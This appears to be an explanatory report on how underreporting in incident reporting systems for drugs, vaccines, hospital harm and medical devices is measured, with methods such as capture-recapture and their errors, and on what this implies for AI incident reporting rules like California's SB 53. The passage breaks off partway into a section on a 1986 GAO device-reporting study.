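# Underreporting in incident reporting systems and what it implies for AI

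## What is an underreporting rate, and how can unreported events be counted?

Underreporting is the gap between the number of harmful events that happen and the number that reach a system meant to record them. Regulators of medicines, medical devices, hospitals and workplaces have run incident reporting systems for decades, and researchers in each of these fields have tried to measure how many events go unreported. Governments are now setting up similar systems for artificial intelligence. How much they can learn from a count of reported incidents depends on the share of all incidents that people report, which the count doesn't include.

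### Passive and active surveillance

Passive surveillance means learning of harmful events only from reports that others send in. For example, a doctor sees a rash after a patient takes a new drug and fills in a form, or a manufacturer hears of a failed implant and notifies the regulator. Active surveillance means looking for harmful events systematically, such as by reviewing every patient record in a sample. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes it, in guidance on monitoring drugs after approval, as an attempt to count adverse events completely through a continuous process organised in advance. Its examples include reviewing records at selected hospitals and sending a questionnaire at fixed intervals to every doctor who prescribed a drug.

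*Infectious disease surveillance system descriptors*, a proposed scheme for classifying disease-reporting systems, calls a system passive if nobody prompts the people who hold the information, and active if the surveillance unit regularly contacts them to ask for it. The scheme also has an intermediate form, "passive with zero reporting", in which clinics send a report at set intervals even if they have seen no cases. This lets the regulator distinguish a clinic with nothing to report from one that has stopped reporting, but it does not find hidden cases.

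A reporting system can be passive even when the law requires reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, yet FDA's page on its database of these reports, *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, calls it a passive surveillance system. The duty begins only when the company or hospital becomes aware of information suggesting that a device may have contributed to the harm, and FDA does not search for cases that no one notices. A legal duty also does not guarantee compliance. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that hospitals had externally reported 5 of the 15 harm events it examined that they had recorded internally and that federal or state rules required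 them to report.

### The reported share and related terms

The reported share, written *p*, is the fraction of all events of a defined kind that reaches the reporting system. The underreporting rate is one minus the reported share. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) found a median underreporting rate of 94% across 37 studies. At that rate, 6 events in 100 reach the system.

High underreporting rates are easy to misread because a small difference between two rates can mean a large difference in the number of events. If 30 events are reported, the total is 500 at an underreporting rate of 94% and 1,000 at 97%.

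The incident count is the number of reports, or of distinct reported events, that a system holds for a period. It is the product of three quantities:

incident count = exposure × event rate × reported share

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as doses given, hours worked or conversations held. Suppose people use a product a million times, 5 uses in 10,000 end in harm, and *p* is 6%. The count of reports is then 30. If it rises to 60 the next year, the product may have become twice as dangerous, people may have used it twice as much, or a larger share of the victims may have reported. The count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. FDA says that nobody can work out how often an event happens from its device reports, because some events go unreported and the agency does not know how often people use the devices.

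The background rate is how often an event would happen without the product under suspicion. For example, some people who take a new drug would have had a stroke or headache without it. A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a new or increased risk and calls for investigation. According to FDA's drug guidance, the lack of a signal does not mean there is no problem. Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity or an official warning rather than by more harm. (FDA uses the term more narrowly, for organised efforts to get health professionals to report.) An out-of-scope event is a harmful event or near miss that the reporting rule does not require anyone to report.

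These quantities matter for AI because legislators have begun to rely on incident reports for evidence they do not yet have. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment of how to implement California's frontier AI law, SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but delay may leave society open to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence, partly through disclosures from AI companies and information about incidents, and it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A related proposal is to hold back regulation until evidence of harm has accumulated. One way to do this is with a trigger rule, under which regulators act once reported incidents reach a set number, rate or trend. Because such a rule responds to reports, how much harm happens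 before it takes effect depends on *p*.

To estimate *p*, researchers need some information about the events that nobody reported. They have four main ways to get it, and each tends to go wrong in a different way.

### Comparing reports with intensive monitoring

The most direct method of counting unreported events is to search thoroughly for every harmful event in a group of patients or workers, then check how many of those events are in the reporting system. The review that found the 94% median defined underreporting as the percentage of drug reactions found by intensive data collection that never reached the relevant reporting system.

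HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) counted unreported events by checking whether hospitals' incident systems contained harm that investigators had already found. The investigators had reviewed the care of 770 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018, and found that 299 of them had been harmed. They then asked the hospitals whether their incident systems contained these events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered, covering 266 events. The systems lacked 49% of the events, and the investigators could not tell for another 16%. The underreporting rate is therefore between 49%, if the systems contained all the unclear events, and 65%, if they contained none of them.

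The method's main error is treating the intensive search as the truth. Events that the search misses are left out of the calculation. They are probably less likely than average to have been reported, because a harm that left no trace in the patient's record is hard for anyone to notice, so the estimate of *p* comes out too high. Reviewers can also err in the other direction, by counting as harm what staff regarded as a normal part of treatment. In the OIG study, staff did not consider 46% of the unreported events to be harm. Whether those cases are reporting failures or disagreements about the meaning of "harm" is a judgment call that changes the estimate considerably.

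Intensive monitoring is also expensive, so samples tend to be small and come from places willing to take part. A hospital that agrees to close scrutiny may well report better than one that refuses. FDA lists selection bias, small numbers and cost among the weaknesses of monitoring at selected sites.

### Dividing reports by a known rate

The second method does not need to trace individual cases. If controlled studies have established how often an event really occurs, researchers can compare that rate with the rate at which reports arrive:

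reported share = (reports ÷ exposure) ÷ true event rate

Rosenthal and Chen used this ratio for vaccines in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events* (1995). Miller, McNeil and colleagues did the same with newer data in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020). That system, VAERS, is the main US passive system for vaccines and takes reports from health workers, manufacturers and the public. For the true rates, Miller's team used the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of healthcare organisations whose electronic records link each vaccination to the patient's later health. After the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, VAERS received 1.31 reports of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) per million doses, while the Datalink rate was 5.14 per million. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a reported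 share of 25%.

The "true" rate is often uncertain because it rests on very few cases. The Datalink figure of 5.14 per million works out at three cases in 584,103 doses. By the usual statistics for rare events, three observed cases are compatible with a real rate from about 1 to 15 per million, and so with a reported share from about 9% to 100%. The highest share that Miller and colleagues found for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, was 64%, after a vaccine against human papillomavirus. The denominator for that share was based on a single case among 2,773,185 doses, so a second case would have halved the share to 32%.

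This method typically goes wrong when the top and bottom of the fraction don't match. Manufacturers know how many doses they distributed, but clinics don't give all of them, so dividing reports by doses distributed makes the reporting rate too low, and *p* with it. Time windows can also differ. In the papillomavirus comparison, the Datalink counted cases that began within 42 days of vaccination, while the VAERS figure included cases that began up to 200 days after it, which pushes *p* up. *p* will also be too high if the reports include events that would have happened anyway but the controlled study counts only events that the product caused.

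*Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017), a study of FDA's database of drug reactions, divided the number of reports by estimates of drug use from surveys of outpatient care, then compared the result with the rates expected from drug labels and published papers. For biologics, one class of drugs, the estimated share of reactions that were reported ran from 0.002% to more than 100%. A share above 100% is impossible, so for at least some of those drugs, the reports and the expected rates must have covered different patients or different events. There is no reason to think that the estimates below 100% were free of the same problem.

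### Asking the people harmed

Researchers can also survey people who may have been harmed. For example, they can ask a sample of workers whether they were injured at work in the past year, and then ask those who were whether they told their employer or claimed compensation. The proportion who did is the reported share. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviews 20 studies of how often and why US workers fail to report injuries and illnesses.

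Unlike the other methods, surveys can show where a report was lost. An injury report usually goes through several steps before it reaches a national register. If half of injured workers tell their employer, and employers pass on half of those reports, the register records a quarter of the injuries. A survey of workers measures only the first step, so its figure of 50% would be correct for that step but twice the share that reaches the regulator.

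The main source of error is that the answers depend on what people noticed, remembered and understood. People remember an injury better if they filled in a form and argued with an insurer than if they put on a plaster and went back to work, which makes *p* look too high. They may also blame their work for an ailment with another cause, which makes *p* look too low. The answers also leave out people who died and people who do not know that something harmed them.

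Where surveys are feasible, they can find many events that never reach institutions. *The impact of diarrhoea measurement methods for under 5s*, a meta-analysis of childhood diarrhoea in low- and middle-income countries, compared studies that surveyed households with studies that counted visits to health facilities. Counting visits gave a rate 97% lower. No study in the analysis used both methods on the same children, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment between different populations, but the gap is too wide for that to explain most of it. The likely reason is that most parents do not take a child with diarrhoea to a clinic.

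### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates a total, including unseen cases, from the overlap between two incomplete lists. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study of deaths at work, traces the method to the Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen, who estimated the number of plaice in a fjord in the 1890s. A biologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then makes a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of the population.

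For incidents, two lists take the place of the two catches. The formula is

estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

If list A has 60 events, list B has 40, and 12 are on both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Not on list A | 28 | 112 (estimated) | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

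List B can be used to estimate how complete list A is. Of the 40 events on list B, 12 (30%) are also on list A. If list A also includes 30% of the events that are not on list B, then its 60 events are 30% of all events, and the total is 200. The two lists together contain 88 different events, which leaves 112 on neither.

An overlap of 12 is small and could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applied the method to patient databases, used a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers. With the figures above, that version gives an estimate of 191, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 117 to 265. The paper also lists four conditions for a sound estimate: the population must be well defined and closed, researchers must be able to tell when two entries describe the same event, the lists must be independent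 of each other, and every event must have the same chance of getting onto a given list.

Dependence between the lists is the biggest problem. Suppose there are 200 events, but the people who compile lists A and B read the same newspapers. The lists still contain 60 and 40 events, but they now share 24 instead of 12. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, half the true number. Overlap from a common source looks the same as overlap from thorough coverage. Two AI incident databases that gathered their cases from the news would have this problem.

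The estimated total can also be too low when both lists are more likely to include the same kind of event, even if neither list borrows from the other. Suppose the true total is again 200 events, of which 100 are conspicuous and 100 obscure. List A includes 50 of the conspicuous events and 10 of the obscure ones, and list B includes 35 and 5. The lists are independent within each group, so the expected overlap is 17.5 conspicuous events and 0.5 obscure ones, or 18 in total. The formula then gives a total of 133, so list A seems to hold 45% of all events when it holds 30%. The obscure events barely affect the calculation because both lists miss most of them.

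In *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2015), Banks, Couzens and Planty compared two government lists of killings by US police over eight years. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had listed 3,620 deaths and the FBI had listed 3,385. From the overlap, and after some adjustments, they estimated a total of at least 7,427, with 2,103 deaths on neither list. They acknowledged that the lists were not independent, since some of the state officials who supplied the Bureau relied on the same reporting channels as the FBI's list.

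Patrick Ball and Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who estimate death tolls in armed conflicts, argued that the real number was probably much greater. Their *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* pointed out that 26 states had found their cases for the Bureau solely through public media, and that a death that attracts press attention is probably also more likely to enter the FBI's records. Their follow-up, *How many police homicides in the US?*, estimated the size of this effect. They measured the dependence between pairs of homicide lists in countries where they had three or more lists, and applied it to the American data. With the dependence seen in Colombia, whose official lists they thought most similar, the estimate rose to about 10,000, with a range of 7,931 to 13,965. The Bureau's list would then hold about 36% of the deaths rather than 49%. The correction depends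 on how well the Colombian figure fits the United States, which two lists cannot test, so the size of the error is much less certain than its direction.

Dependence can also make the estimated total too high, because people who have reported to one body may think they need not report to another, which shrinks the overlap. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If spelling mistakes hide 3 of the 12 shared events in the example, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. Researchers therefore match records carefully. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001), which estimated that VAERS had received 47% of cases of a bowel obstruction in infants after a rotavirus vaccine, matched cases on birth date, sex, state, date of vaccination and date of diagnosis.

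One partial remedy for dependence is to split the events into groups and estimate each group separately, so that severe cases, which tend to reach every list, do not distort the figure for mild ones. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) reports 70,063 work injuries in Sweden's national register, 44,075 in an insurer's records and 31,189 in both. The plain formula gives about 99,000 injuries. Adding up the paper's separate estimates for three levels of severity gives almost the same total, so differences in severity seem to have had little effect on the estimate in that case. But splitting removes only the dependence that comes from traits the researchers recorded.

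Papers can differ in what they mean by "under-reporting". In the Swedish study, Kreshpaj and colleagues use it for injuries missing from both lists, about 16% of the total. The underreporting rate as defined above is the share missing from the national register, about 29%.

A third list helps more because analysts can use it to assess the dependence between the first two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French studies, recommends at least three sources for this reason, but only one of the studies it covered had used three. The cleanest solution is for investigators to create an independent second list themselves. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains that they can do this by drawing a random sample of the target population and looking for cases there. Random selection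 does not depend on who reported, so the two lists cannot be dependent in the way the police lists were. This method adds a small amount of active surveillance to a passive system, and it requires a population that someone can list and sample.

### The definition of an event and the effort of looking

All four methods produce a fraction whose denominator includes only the harm that met a particular definition and that a particular search found.

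Miller and colleagues give two figures for the share of anaphylaxis cases after the same pneumococcal vaccine that were reported to VAERS. The share was 13% when they counted only reports that met a standard case definition or included a physician's diagnosis, and 27% when they counted any report containing the right search terms. The years covered differ somewhat but mostly overlap. The lower figure is the fairer comparison because the Datalink cases in the denominator had all met the standard definition, while the higher figure compares unconfirmed reports with confirmed cases.

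The reported share depends just as much on the scope of the reporting rule. The 15 hospital events that HHS OIG traced to the external reporting systems were among 94 that the hospitals had recorded internally. No federal or state rule required the hospitals to report the other 79. The systems received 5 reports, which is 33% of the events that hospitals had to report and 5% of all the events they had recorded. The first figure measures how well hospitals obeyed the rule, and the second is closer to the share of known harm that the authorities could see.

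How hard investigators look for events can change the estimate by far more than that. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States* lists several counts of headaches after vaccination. One analysis of VAERS found 95 among 665,000 people who had received smallpox vaccine. Investigators who actively followed 526 vaccinated military personnel also found 95. Together, these counts imply that less than a tenth of one percent of headaches were reported. But another VAERS analysis, of 38,885 civilians, found at least 110 headaches, about twenty times as many per person from the same passive system. A trial that followed 680 volunteers received reports of 294 headaches in six days, more than twice the rate among the military personnel. Depending on which VAERS count is compared with which active count, the reported share ranges from about 0.03% to 1.6%. None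 of these figures is the reported share of headaches caused by the vaccine, because headaches have a high background rate and a closer search also finds more of those that would have happened anyway.

A reporting system's staff can change the figures in the same way. The Bureau of Justice Statistics received an average of 406 reports of police killings a year up to 2008. Its staff then began searching the web for possible cases and sending them to the states for confirmation, and the number rose to 496 in 2009 and 689 in 2011. Banks and colleagues attributed most of the 70% rise between the earlier average and 2011 to better searching. They estimated that by 2011 the list held 69% of all such deaths.

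## How many adverse reactions to drugs and vaccines go unreported?

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates of the share of drug reactions that go unreported. The median underreporting rate was 94%, a figure later papers often quote, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

That means between 2% and 18% of reactions were reported, so 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions. Roughly a quarter of the studies found a share below 2%, and another quarter found one above 18%.

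The review found no significant difference in underreporting between general practice and hospitals, but severity seems to have mattered more in general practice. In five of the ten general practice studies, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, so a serious reaction was about four times as likely to be reported as the average one. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Across nineteen studies of specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was 85%.

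### Why the median is not a constant

The 94% figure summarizes a collection of studies in which a small study of one clinic counts as much as a national one. It also depends on the mix of reactions that each study counted. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reactions are mild and 100 are serious, and doctors report 2% of the mild ones and 20% of the serious ones. They will report 38 reactions, or 3.8%. If half of the reactions were serious, the same doctors reporting at the same rates would report 110, or 11%. Applying 94% to serious reactions alone can therefore considerably exaggerate their total. With the 85% median for specific serious reactions, each report stands for about 7 events, instead of the 17 implied by 94%.

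The studies also measured reporting to different systems, some local and others regional or national, and a form that reaches a hospital committee may not reach the national regulator. The studies are also old. In 2006, the review listed internet reporting and direct reporting by patients as developments whose effects researchers still had to assess.

Later papers sometimes overlook these limits. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention*, a study from Saudi Arabia, introduces the problem in that country by citing the 94% median as a figure for reporting systems internationally. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, write that underreporting is "as high as 94%", which presents the median of the studies as their maximum. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in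 Germany* (2026) is more careful and calls the extent of underreporting unknown, but its only figure is another estimate from 2006, that 5% to 10% of reactions reach the authorities.

### One reaction to several statins

A fairer comparison looks at the same reaction across different drugs. *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA* (2008) did this for statins, which lower cholesterol, and one of their rare side effects, rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that can damage the kidneys. The researchers calculated the expected number of US cases by multiplying the rate at which statin users were hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis, taken from a population-based study, by national estimates of statin use. They then compared that number with the cases in FDA's database.

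The estimated reported share was 5.0% for atorvastatin, 14.2% for simvastatin and 31.2% for cerivastatin. No share could be calculated for pravastatin, which the study also covered, because none of its users in the population-based study developed the condition. For all the statins together the share was 17.7%, and without cerivastatin it was 9.9%.

FDA thus received one report for about every 20 hospital cases under atorvastatin and one for about every 3 under cerivastatin. If the two drugs had been equally dangerous and equally popular, FDA would still have received six times as many reports about cerivastatin. Anyone comparing the drugs by reports per prescription would therefore have misjudged how much their risks differed.

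Publicity probably explains part of the gap. Doctors received a warning letter about cerivastatin during the period, and the estimated share of cases reported to FDA rose from 14.8% before the letter to 35.0% after it. That change alone would multiply the number of reports by 2.4 with no change in harm. The share before the letter was almost the same as simvastatin's, so stimulated reporting could account for the whole difference between those two drugs. The letter can't explain why atorvastatin's share was only a third as large. A before-and-after comparison of one drug also can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same months. The paper concluded that 5% to 15% of cases reach FDA when nothing stimulates reporting.

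Rhabdomyolysis puts people in hospital, so it is probably among the better-reported effects of statins. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* covered a wider set of statin reactions and found reported shares from roughly 0.01% to 44%, a more than four-thousandfold difference. For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in dose can make the drug toxic or ineffective, the estimates ran from 20% to above 100%. FDA received reports of about 20% to 33% of the minimum expected number of serious events for these drugs and for biologics. The method produced impossible values for some drugs, so neither end of these ranges is very reliable. But even a tenfold error would still leave very large differences between one statin reaction and another.

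### Vaccines

Estimates for VAERS, the US vaccine system, vary nearly as much.

| Event | Vaccine | Share reaching VAERS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | Measles, mumps and rubella | Under 1% | Rosenthal and Chen |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | Seasonal influenza, 2012–13 | 12% | Miller and colleagues |
| Anaphylaxis | Six vaccines in routine use | 13–27% | Miller and colleagues |
| Intussusception (bowel obstruction) | Rotavirus | 47% | *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* |
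| Paralytic polio | Oral polio | 68% | Rosenthal and Chen |
| Anaphylaxis | Pandemic influenza, 2009 | 76% | Miller and colleagues |

The contrast between rash and polio is the easiest to understand. Rashes are common in small children, have many causes and usually go away. The oral polio vaccine contains live virus, which paralyses someone about once in 2.4 million doses, according to *Surveillance for Safety After Immunization*, a review by Zhou, Pool and colleagues of the first eleven full years of VAERS. Paralysis is hard to overlook, and because the vaccine had eliminated the wild virus from the United States, the vaccine was the obvious explanation for a new case. The review gives a slightly wider estimate of the share of these polio cases that were reported, 68% to 72%.

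Most mild events are never reported to VAERS, but they still make up most of its reports because they are so much more common than serious ones. Of the 128,717 reports VAERS received from 1991 to 2001, 14.2% described a serious event and a quarter mentioned fever.

The 47% for intussusception is largely a measure of reporting after a national warning. It comes from a capture-recapture study that identified 84 cases in 19 states between December 1998 and June 1999. By 7 July 1999, according to Zhou and colleagues, VAERS had received just 15 reports of intussusception after the rotavirus vaccine from the whole country. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a warning in mid-July, and reports peaked soon afterwards. By December the total was 121, all in infants vaccinated before 17 July. If the study's 84 cases are different infants, as its wording suggests, then 47%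 means that VAERS eventually held reports on at least 39 of them, most of which must have arrived after the early-July count. The 15 earlier reports amount to at most 18% of the 84 cases. Some of the later reports would have come in without the warning, since paperwork takes time, but the 47% is still a poor guide to how much VAERS catches before anyone suspects a problem, which is the period when a regulator most needs to know.

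The share of anaphylaxis cases reported to VAERS also varied by vaccine. Miller and colleagues put it at 13% for seasonal influenza vaccines, 21% for chickenpox, 24% for both shingles and human papillomavirus, and 76% for the inactivated vaccine against the 2009 influenza pandemic. The pandemic figure rests on only three cases in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the source of the true rates, so it could plausibly be as low as 26%, while the seasonal figure could be as high as 22%. The gap therefore looks real, though its size is very uncertain. Both vaccines protect against influenza, and a severe allergic reaction looks the same after either. But reporting got more attention during the pandemic, when health authorities printed VAERS information on the cards that vaccinated people took home and encouraged doctors to report.

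The same campaign had less effect on reporting of Guillain-Barré syndrome, even though CDC worked with the American Academy of Neurology to promote it. Miller and colleagues estimate that 22% of cases after the pandemic vaccine were reported in the general population. Among men aged 17 to 44, the share was 15% for civilians and 55% for the armed forces, which they suggest may reflect military policy on reporting. These two figures are based on eight and five reports respectively. Both are probably too low, because they use a true rate for people of all ages and the syndrome is rarer in the young, so the difference between them is more believable than either figure.

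Guillain-Barré syndrome is severe enough that almost every patient sees a doctor. But it can take weeks to appear after a vaccination, whereas anaphylaxis usually begins within minutes or hours. The neurologists and intensive care specialists who treat Guillain-Barré rarely give vaccines. Miller and colleagues point out that these specialists may not know the patient had one recently. They also think the 12% figure for the 2012–13 seasonal vaccine is an underestimate, because it is based on doses distributed.

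When a vaccine is under intense scrutiny, most cases of an event as conspicuous as anaphylaxis may be reported. *Anaphylactic Reactions to COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023) calculated rates from passive reports in two large databases and found that they agreed well with rates from population-based data. Taken at face value, this means that close to 100% of cases were reported. However, unconfirmed reports may have made up for some of the missing ones, and the paper lists underreporting as a likely limitation.

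Scrutiny of a vaccine increases reporting less when the event has an obvious explanation other than the vaccine. *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women*, a study from Taiwan, compared a passive reporting system, which held 16 miscarriages after pandemic influenza vaccination, with a linked database of health records, which held 135. Only 6 were on both lists. Capture-recapture gave an estimated total of 329, of which the passive system had received 5% (95% interval 3% to 8%). Miscarriage is common without any vaccine, and the study puts the local background rate at 12.8 per 100 pregnancies. The estimated rate among vaccinated women was only 2.3 per 100, which gives no sign that the vaccine caused miscarriages. The rate may be low because many of the women were vaccinated after the early weeks, when most miscarriages happen, or because both lists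 missed many cases, in which case the true reported share is below 5%.

Some harm goes unreported because it can't be detected without a test. According to *Myocarditis and pericarditis recovery following smallpox vaccine 2002–2016* (2023), VAERS received 13.8 reports of heart inflammation per 100,000 people given the smallpox vaccine. Prospective studies that monitored people with electrocardiograms and markers of heart injury found between 78 and 346 cases per 100,000. These figures imply that about 4% to 18% of cases were reported. Part of the gap is probably inflammation without symptoms, which patients and doctors would have had no reason to report. Whether a regulator should count this inflammation as missing harm depends on whether it damages anyone's health later.

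### Recent comparisons in hospitals

The newer hospital studies do not suggest that electronic records have solved underreporting, at least where someone must still decide to fill in a form.

Hao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, followed 500 cancer patients treated at one hospital in Hebei, China, between 2020 and 2024. In the active arm, software flagged abnormal prescriptions, laboratory results and scans, and doctors reviewed what it found. This method identified 160 reactions, compared with 50 from voluntary reports by staff and patients. It took 4.2 days on average to detect a reaction, compared with 10.7 for voluntary reports.

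Voluntary reporting and monitoring did not find all the same reactions, so the reported share is not simply 50 out of 160, or 31%. The paper counts 185 reactions in all. If that is the number of distinct reactions that either method found, only 25 were found by both. Voluntary reports would then have included 16% of the 160 reactions that monitoring detected and 27% of all 185, and monitoring would have missed half of the 50 reactions that people reported. An active search of electronic records is evidently a poor measure of the true number of reactions, since people notice things that laboratory values don't show.

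The capture-recapture formula gives a total of 320 reactions, including 135 on neither list. This is probably too high, because Hao and colleagues describe monitoring as better at finding mild reactions and voluntary reports as mostly concerning severe ones. Lists that capture different kinds of events overlap less than independent lists would, which inflates the estimate. A reported share between 16% and 27% seems reasonable for this hospital.

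The study's figures conflict, so they can't show how the share changed with severity. The study lists 80 mild reactions overall but 95 from monitoring alone, and 52 severe reactions overall but at most 35 from the two methods combined. Hao and colleagues caution that the gap between the methods likely reflects how little staff at their hospital used voluntary reporting, so it may not generalize to other hospitals.

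Staff at a second Chinese hospital reported a far smaller share of adverse events. *Active surveillance of adverse drug events in hospitalized patients* (2025) covers 626 people in Guangzhou who took targeted drugs for pulmonary arterial hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). Reviewers searched patient records using a "trigger tool", a list of clues that a drug may have done harm, and found adverse drug events in 110 patients. Staff had reported 2 of them, or 1.8%. The shares at the two hospitals differ by about ten times, although the hospitals are in the same country and the study years overlap. The drugs and search methods were different, and nobody has separated those effects from differences in how willing the staff were to report.

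The Australian studies that Aung and colleagues review found much better reporting of dramatic reactions. Staff at one hospital had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. In two other studies, reports had been submitted for 47.5% of 80 patients with anaphylaxis after drugs other than antimicrobials, and for 43.7% of 222 episodes of anaphylaxis after antimicrobials. The 43.7% figure is for reports to the hospitals' own systems, so the share reaching a national regulator could be much lower.

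### Severity, novelty and an obvious link to the product

Across these studies, people are more likely to report a reaction when it is severe, when the product is new or in the news, and when the product seems the obvious cause. The evidence for each factor is uneven, and the three often occur together.

Some of the clearest evidence that novelty affects reporting comes from the chickenpox vaccine, which came onto the US market in 1995. Zhou and colleagues found that VAERS received the most reports soon afterwards, and that the number then fell continuously while the number of doses distributed rose. The proportion of serious reports stayed between 3.7% and 6.3%. Unless the vaccine became much safer or went to very different people, the share of reactions reported must have dropped as doctors got used to it. Physicians' accounts fit this. Aung and colleagues cite a study that put the probability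 of reporting a serious, previously unknown reaction at 81.1% for a new drug and 72.9% for an established one. For a known reaction to a new drug, it was 65.2%. These probabilities are far above most measured reporting rates, so they are better evidence of what doctors think is worth reporting than of what they report.

*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) compared a year of voluntary reports to a German medical commission with reactions that researchers recorded systematically in hospital emergency departments. New drugs and drugs under discussion in the media featured often in the voluntary reports. The patients in those reports were a median of 12 years younger than the emergency patients and took a median of two drugs rather than seven. Emergency departments see older and sicker people than doctors' surgeries do, which accounts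 for some of this. But it is also harder to attribute a reaction to one drug when the patient takes seven, and an old person's fall or confusion has many possible causes. If this difficulty leads to fewer reports, reactions are most underreported among the patients who take the most medicines.

Severity is the best-supported predictor of reporting, given the fourfold difference in general practice and the gap between rash and polio, but most cases of a severe reaction can still go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a drug reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, and it is often fatal. Aung and colleagues cite a study of 674 cases in Canada over six years, of which 4%, or about 27, reached the national monitoring programme. The disease is severe, rare and strongly associated with drugs, all of which usually make doctors more likely to report a reaction. The contrast with the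 71.6% at the Australian hospital suggests that local practice, and where researchers look for the report, can matter more than how severe the reaction is.

Switzerland is a useful test because the law there requires health professionals to report serious reactions, including any that lead to a hospital stay. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (2026) cites studies in which only 3% to 12% of admissions and readmissions due to drug reactions were reported. *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* (2026) cites a 2023 study covering eight years, in which 5% of such admissions were reported, rising to 12% when the patient then died in hospital.

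## How many medical device failures and hospital injuries go unreported?

Unlike the Swiss rules for drug reactions, US law on medical devices relies mainly on manufacturers to report failures, and a manufacturer usually learns of a failure only if someone at the hospital tells it. Manufacturers never hear about many failures. Some reports reach FDA months late, and for two decades the agency kept millions of others out of its public database. In each case outsiders see too few reports, but they may still find late and unpublished reports eventually, while an event that nobody reported usually leaves nothing for them to find.

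### From the ward to FDA's database

Suppose an infusion pump gives a hospital patient too much of a drug. A nurse has to notice the overdose, suspect the pump rather than the patient's illness or the settings, and enter the event in the hospital's incident log. Someone at the hospital then has to determine whether the law requires a report outside the hospital. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, that requirement depends on what happened to the patient.

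| Event | Whom the hospital must tell | Whom the manufacturer must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Death | FDA and the manufacturer, within 10 working days | FDA, within 30 days |
| Serious injury | The manufacturer, within 10 working days (FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown) | FDA, within 30 days |
| Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | Nobody | FDA, within 30 days |

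All these deadlines run from the day the hospital or company becomes aware of the event. Manufacturers get only 5 working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The hospital rules also cover nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices.

If a nurse catches a pump's error before it hurts anyone, the hospital doesn't have to report it, even if the same fault could kill the next patient. If a patient is seriously injured but survives, the hospital must tell the manufacturer. FDA then depends on the manufacturer for a prompt report, although hospitals also send FDA a yearly summary of the deaths and serious injuries they have reported.

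The manufacturer has to keep a file of complaints, including spoken ones, and decide whether each one meets the criteria for a report. Reports that reach FDA go into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the public device database. A failure may be missing from MAUDE because nobody connected the harm with the device, the hospital told no one, a sales office didn't pass the complaint on, or the manufacturer decided it didn't qualify.

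### The 1986 study

In the 1980s, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, measured how many reports were lost along this path. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that FDA had received no report of 99% of the device problems that hospital staff described. Chelimsky (1987), who directed the division that did the study, explains how GAO arrived at the figure in testimony also titled *Medical Devices*.

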